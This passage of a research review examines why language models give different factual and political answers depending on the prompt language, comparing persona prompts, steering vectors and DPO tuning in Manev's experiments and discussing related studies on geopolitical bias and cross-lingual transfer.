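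Ten answers are very few for this measure. Two batches of ten drawn from the same even split between two answers would differ by two or more answers about half the time, which gives a distance of at least 0.17. Chance differences are larger when a question has many good answers. If a model chose evenly among five occupations in both languages, the two batches would be more than 0.3 apart on average by chance alone. Some of the difference between capitals (0.13) and occupations (0.41) in Manev's first measurements may therefore come from the number of possible answers rather than from language. Comparing two batches of English answers would show how much.

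### A persona, a vector and extra training

The persona prompt told the model to adopt "the perspective of a typical person born, raised, and currently living in" Germany, Spain or Bulgaria, and to rely on what such a person would consider factual.

For steering, Manev used contrastive activation addition, the difference-of-averages method of Panickssery and colleagues. He paired an answer the model prefers in English with one it prefers in the target language, and attached both to the same English question so that the effect of language largely cancelled out. He tried each vector in 720 combinations of 48 layers and 15 strengths, then tested the best combination on separate questions.

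The third method was preference tuning with DPO, which compares the model's probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers with those from before the tuning:

margin = log(new P / old P) for the preferred answer − log(new P / old P) for the rejected answer

If tuning raises the probability of the preferred answer from 20% to 40% and lowers that of the rejected one from 60% to 40%, the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one triple. The margin is the log of that change, log 2 − log ⅔ = log 3 ≈ 1.1. Training pushes the margin up, but less strongly as it grows.

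Manev trained adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model while its original weights stay unchanged. Manev trained one kind on the same factual pairs used for the steering vectors, and another on everyday scenarios, 50 for each target language. In one German scenario, you have a dozen empty plastic bottles at home. The preferred answer is to return them to a machine at the shop for the deposit, and the rejected answer is to put them in the recycling bin.

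He built the factual pairs in three ways, from a strict version that kept only answers unique to one language to a loose one that also paired identical answers. With three languages, this makes nine cases. The table gives the distance to the target language's answers. The language columns show the middle version, which gave the most reliable results, and the last column averages all nine cases.

| Method | Bulgarian | German | Spanish | All nine cases |
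|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.583 | 0.524 | 0.466 | 0.597 |
| Persona prompt | 0.490 | 0.396 | 0.411 | 0.528 |
| Steering vector | 0.504 | 0.436 | 0.436 | 0.531 |
| DPO on facts | 0.501 | 0.458 | 0.462 | 0.531 |
| DPO on scenarios | 0.522 | 0.439 | 0.428 | 0.548 |

The persona prompt both reduced the distance and raised the probability of the target language's answers in eight of the nine cases. Steering reduced the distance in eight cases, and both kinds of DPO did so in all nine. None of the Spanish changes was statistically significant. Each language had only about 25 test questions, or about eight in the strict version.

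The first three methods perform about equally well on average, which is surprising for such different interventions. Part of the improvement may be regression to the mean. Manev selected questions whose English and target-language answers had differed in the first run. Some would have differed by chance, and those answers would tend to be closer in a second run even without an intervention. If the baseline figures come from the first run, they exaggerate every method's effect. A new run without any intervention would show how much of the improvement is due to chance.

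### Ordinary facts and new scenarios

The methods differ much more in their side effects and in how far their effects extend beyond the test questions. Manev tested for side effects using facts that had needed no correction, and for broader effects using the everyday scenarios. Both tests were in English. He left the scenario-trained adapter out of the second test because it had been trained on those scenarios.

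| Method | Average change in distance, ordinary facts | Local choice, Bulgaria | Local choice, Germany | Local choice, Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46% | 32% | 20% |
| Persona prompt | 0.003 | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Steering vector | 0.018 | 46% | 32% | 22% |
| DPO on facts | 0.002 | 44% | 32% | 22% |

Steering changed the model's answers on ordinary facts about five times as much as the persona prompt did, mostly for the worse. In one setting, the Bulgarian vector worsened the results for 182 subjects and improved them for 36. These figures measure changes in the distribution of answers, and a changed answer can still be correct.

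Manev judged prompting the best method overall because it worked on the test questions, hardly changed answers about other facts, and was the only method that carried over to the scenarios. It also didn't require searching for a layer and a strength.

The scenario test favours the persona prompt, though. The prompt names a country and tells the model to answer as a local would, which is what the test scores. The vectors and the adapter were trained on pairs about topics such as occupations and citizenship, which contain nothing about scenario topics such as bottle deposits. Veselovsky and colleagues built their culture vectors by naming the country, and a vector made only from questions about people's names also made answers about cities more local. So the failure here may be due as much to the choice of pairs as to steering. The best layers for the vectors in the first table also suggest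 this. They were 40, 46 and 47 of 48, where steering may favour particular words without changing what the model assumes about the user.

It is also unclear whether 86% is the right target. The scenarios exist only in English, so they can't show whether Gemma would return the bottles when asked in German. Veselovsky and colleagues found that changing the language produces far fewer local answers than naming the country, so the persona prompt may well produce too many.

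### A persona is a poor stand-in for a language

Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, gave eight models 600 requests for personal advice, for example about a boyfriend who always answers criticism with "I didn't mean to". They compared the models' answers in twelve other languages with their answers in English as a native speaker of each language.

When asked in English, without the persona, to pick a course of action, the models chose confrontation 34.1% of the time. Working in another language lowered this to 28.8%. The persona lowered it only to 32.3%, about a third of that drop. In free text, the persona produced warmer wording and less concrete advice. It partly preserved the ranking of languages, since those with more confrontation in the native-language answers often had more with the persona too.

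Personas don't remove the effect of language either. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to answer a questionnaire in English, Spanish and French under Argentine political identities, such as *peronista* and *libertario*. Without a persona, Qwen 2.5's answers showed no clear shift between languages, but they did under four of the five identities. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that a national persona and a matching prompt language each moved survey answers towards those of people from that country. Persona and language seem to be separate influences that often move answers in the same direction.

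### Does the language just pick an answer?

Manev concludes that the inconsistency is "at least partly a selection problem". The persona prompt contains no facts about Spassky. If it makes the model answer "France" in English, the model must already have been able to produce that answer in English, and the English question alone had made the other answer more likely.

In *Same question, different history*, Guey and colleagues asked eleven models about 21 disputed inventions in twelve languages. The models named Alexander Popov as an inventor of the radio in 85% of answers in Russian and 48% of answers in other languages. A model that names Popov about half the time in other languages clearly knows about him. Across all the disputes, asking in a claimant's own language multiplied the odds of a mention by 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to 64%. The models named Newton and the Wright brothers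 almost every time in any language. The length of a claimant's Wikipedia article in the language of the question didn't explain the effect, although one article is a crude measure of how much has been written about the claimant in that language.

Selection can't be the full explanation, because a model can also find an answer but fail to put it into words. Von Rad and colleagues give an example in which the model ranks "London" highly in its later layers but fails to produce the Spanish *Londres*. *Lost in Multilinguality* likewise places the main failure in the final layers, where the model switches to the output language. *Paths Not Taken* reports other cases in which the model never forms the right answer, even in English.

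The size of the selection effect is also uncertain. The persona prompt removed only about 12% of the average distance between English and the target languages. The rest could come from sampling noise, answers that the model can't give when prompted in English, or differences between using a German persona and prompting in German.

### From occupations to disputes between states

If a person is both a singer and an actor, a model that gives one occupation in English and the other in German has made no mistake. Two states' claims to the same island are incompatible, but the prompt language could still be selecting between two accounts that the model has learned. GPT-4's answers about Crimea are consistent with this, since its Russian and Ukrainian replies contained much the same facts.

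*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues, including disputes over the Aegean and Kuril islands, Kashmir and Crimea. Seven of the models also answered in the languages of the countries involved. When the countries in a dispute spoke different languages, the models switched sides between the two languages in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, for example, supported Greece's position on the Aegean islands in Greek and Turkey's in Turkish.

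Some of these reversals may come from wording. On Kashmir, rephrasing the English question reversed at least one answer in eight of the nine models. A short argument for the other side had almost as much effect as a change of language. In the seven models that took both tests, the argument changed the stance 27 times over 24 issues, and language changed it 30 times over 18 issues. The language test also had more chances to register a change, because on issues with two languages a change in either one counted. A model that changes sides after one sentence of argument can evidently argue either side, as the selection account requires.

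But answering which side is justified requires judgement as well as recall. A model could have learned both accounts equally well and still give one more weight, perhaps because of its post-training. Manev's questions don't test this, since a question about Spassky's passports doesn't require weighing one against the other. His results make it plausible that a model has both sides' accounts available in English, but they don't show that the prompt language determines which one it favours. How easily an answer about an occupation can be changed is also weak evidence of how easily a position on a border would change.

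### Telling a model to be unbiased

In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov and colleagues collected 109 historical events involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union, and tested prompts on them. Each event has a neutral description and two opposing national views. On the Greek Civil War, the American view is that US aid defended Greek democracy, and the Soviet view is that the aid interfered in Greek affairs. Four models had to say which view was correct, or choose "both incorrect" or "both equally correct".

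They repeated the test with an added instruction to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes, then with each view labelled by country, and finally with the two labels swapped. These are the results for the United States and China, in percent.

| Model | US view, plain | US view, "unbiased" | US view, labelled | Both incorrect, labelled | Both incorrect, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 7.1 | 42.9 |
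| GigaChat-Max | 71.4 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 31.0 | 35.7 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 66.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.6 | 23.8 | 38.1 | 26.2 | 76.2 |

The instruction to be unbiased changed the number of answers for the US view by only one or two out of 42. Some other pairs of countries had larger shifts, but in no consistent direction. A model that rates the American account as the accurate one can follow such an instruction without changing its answer. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to be neutral, it kept about half of its lean towards China. The peacekeeper prompt for BorderLines, which named a standard to follow, halved GPT-4's bias score.

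Telling the models to answer as a Chinese patriot raised GPT-4o-mini's share of answers for China's view from 19% to 95%, and GigaChat's from 14% to 100%. The persona also affected disputes that didn't involve China. In those between the Soviet Union and the United States, GPT-4o-mini's share of answers for the American view fell from 76% to 40%. These shifts are weaker evidence for selection than they seem, because the prompt spelled out both views and the model only had to recognise which one a Chinese patriot would choose.

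When the views were labelled, GigaChat, a Russian model, called both equally correct 62% of the time, up from 14% without labels. When the labels were swapped, three of the models often rejected both views. Salnikov and colleagues suggest that the models may have been confused, but "both incorrect" is a sensible reply to a prompt that presents the American account of the Greek war as the Soviet one. The swap therefore shows that the labels affect the models' answers, but not that the models favour one country's name.

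The finding that language made only a marginal difference also needs qualifying. On the 14 events involving the United States and China, switching from English to Chinese lowered support for the American view from 79% to 57% in GPT-4o-mini and from 71% to 50% in GigaChat, but raised it from 29% to 50% in Qwen. Each change amounts to three events and may be due to chance, but an average over models would hide these changes whether or not they are real. Language may also matter less in this test because the model doesn't have to recall either account.

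### Tuning in English, testing in five languages

Preference tuning could be a more lasting remedy than a prompt if its effects spread between languages. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) tested this in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, using 239 statements from European voting advice websites, which match voters with parties. They put the statements to 15 models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, using many wordings and sampling 30 answers for each, and kept the six models whose answers were reasonably stable.

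These six models differed far more from one another than each did across languages. One exception was environmental protection, which they supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

A model may give similar answers in different languages because the languages share one set of opinions, or because it learned the same opinions separately in each. To test which, Weeber and colleagues used DPO to move two models, Phi 3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, politically to the left or right with English training data only. If the opinions were separate, only the English answers should have moved.

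The training data had 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from party manifestos. To make a model more left-wing, the researchers marked agreement as the preferred answer to left-wing statements and disagreement as the preferred answer to right-wing ones. Agreement and disagreement were therefore preferred equally often, so the model couldn't succeed by agreeing with everything. The experiments that steered models on the Political Compass lacked this safeguard.

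The answers moved by almost the same amount in all five languages. Afterwards, Phi had no significant differences between languages, and Llama had one, on the welfare state after right-wing tuning. Right-wing tuning moved the answers more than left-wing tuning did, because both models had little room to move further left on most issues. The shift also appeared when the models wrote short opinionated texts, although almost all of these texts still leaned left, even after right-wing tuning.

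Other studies find that preference tuning in English carries over to other languages. Weeber and colleagues report that *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) found that DPO on English data reduced social bias in other languages, with no systematic difference between Western and non-Western ones. *CroCo* (2026) trained models on their own answers in several languages, ranked by a scoring model trained only on English preferences. Quality improved in most languages. Its explanation is that DPO needs only the right order within each pair of answers, so scores that are too high or low for a whole language do no harm.

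This kind of transfer may not extend to disputes between states. The five languages are all Western and have plenty of training text, and only one of the eight policy areas concerns foreign policy. French and German speakers also disagree about welfare much less sharply than Russian and Ukrainian speakers disagree about Crimea. Debevc and colleagues tested a wider set of 14 languages and found a common political map, in which a model playing a left-wing libertarian stayed in roughly the same region in every language. But they too measured left-right positions.

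Even if the effects of fine-tuning transferred fully across languages, the gap between two languages would stay as wide as before. The same is true of a steering vector with equal effects in every language. Closing the gap takes training pairs designed to do so, such as the same question in Russian and Ukrainian with the same preferred answer. *Where's Waldo?* (2026), the nearest test so far, used conflicting documents. It asked eight models questions on which two language editions of Wikipedia disagree, and their answers tended to match the edition in the language of the question. Further training reduced this preference by up to 61.5%.
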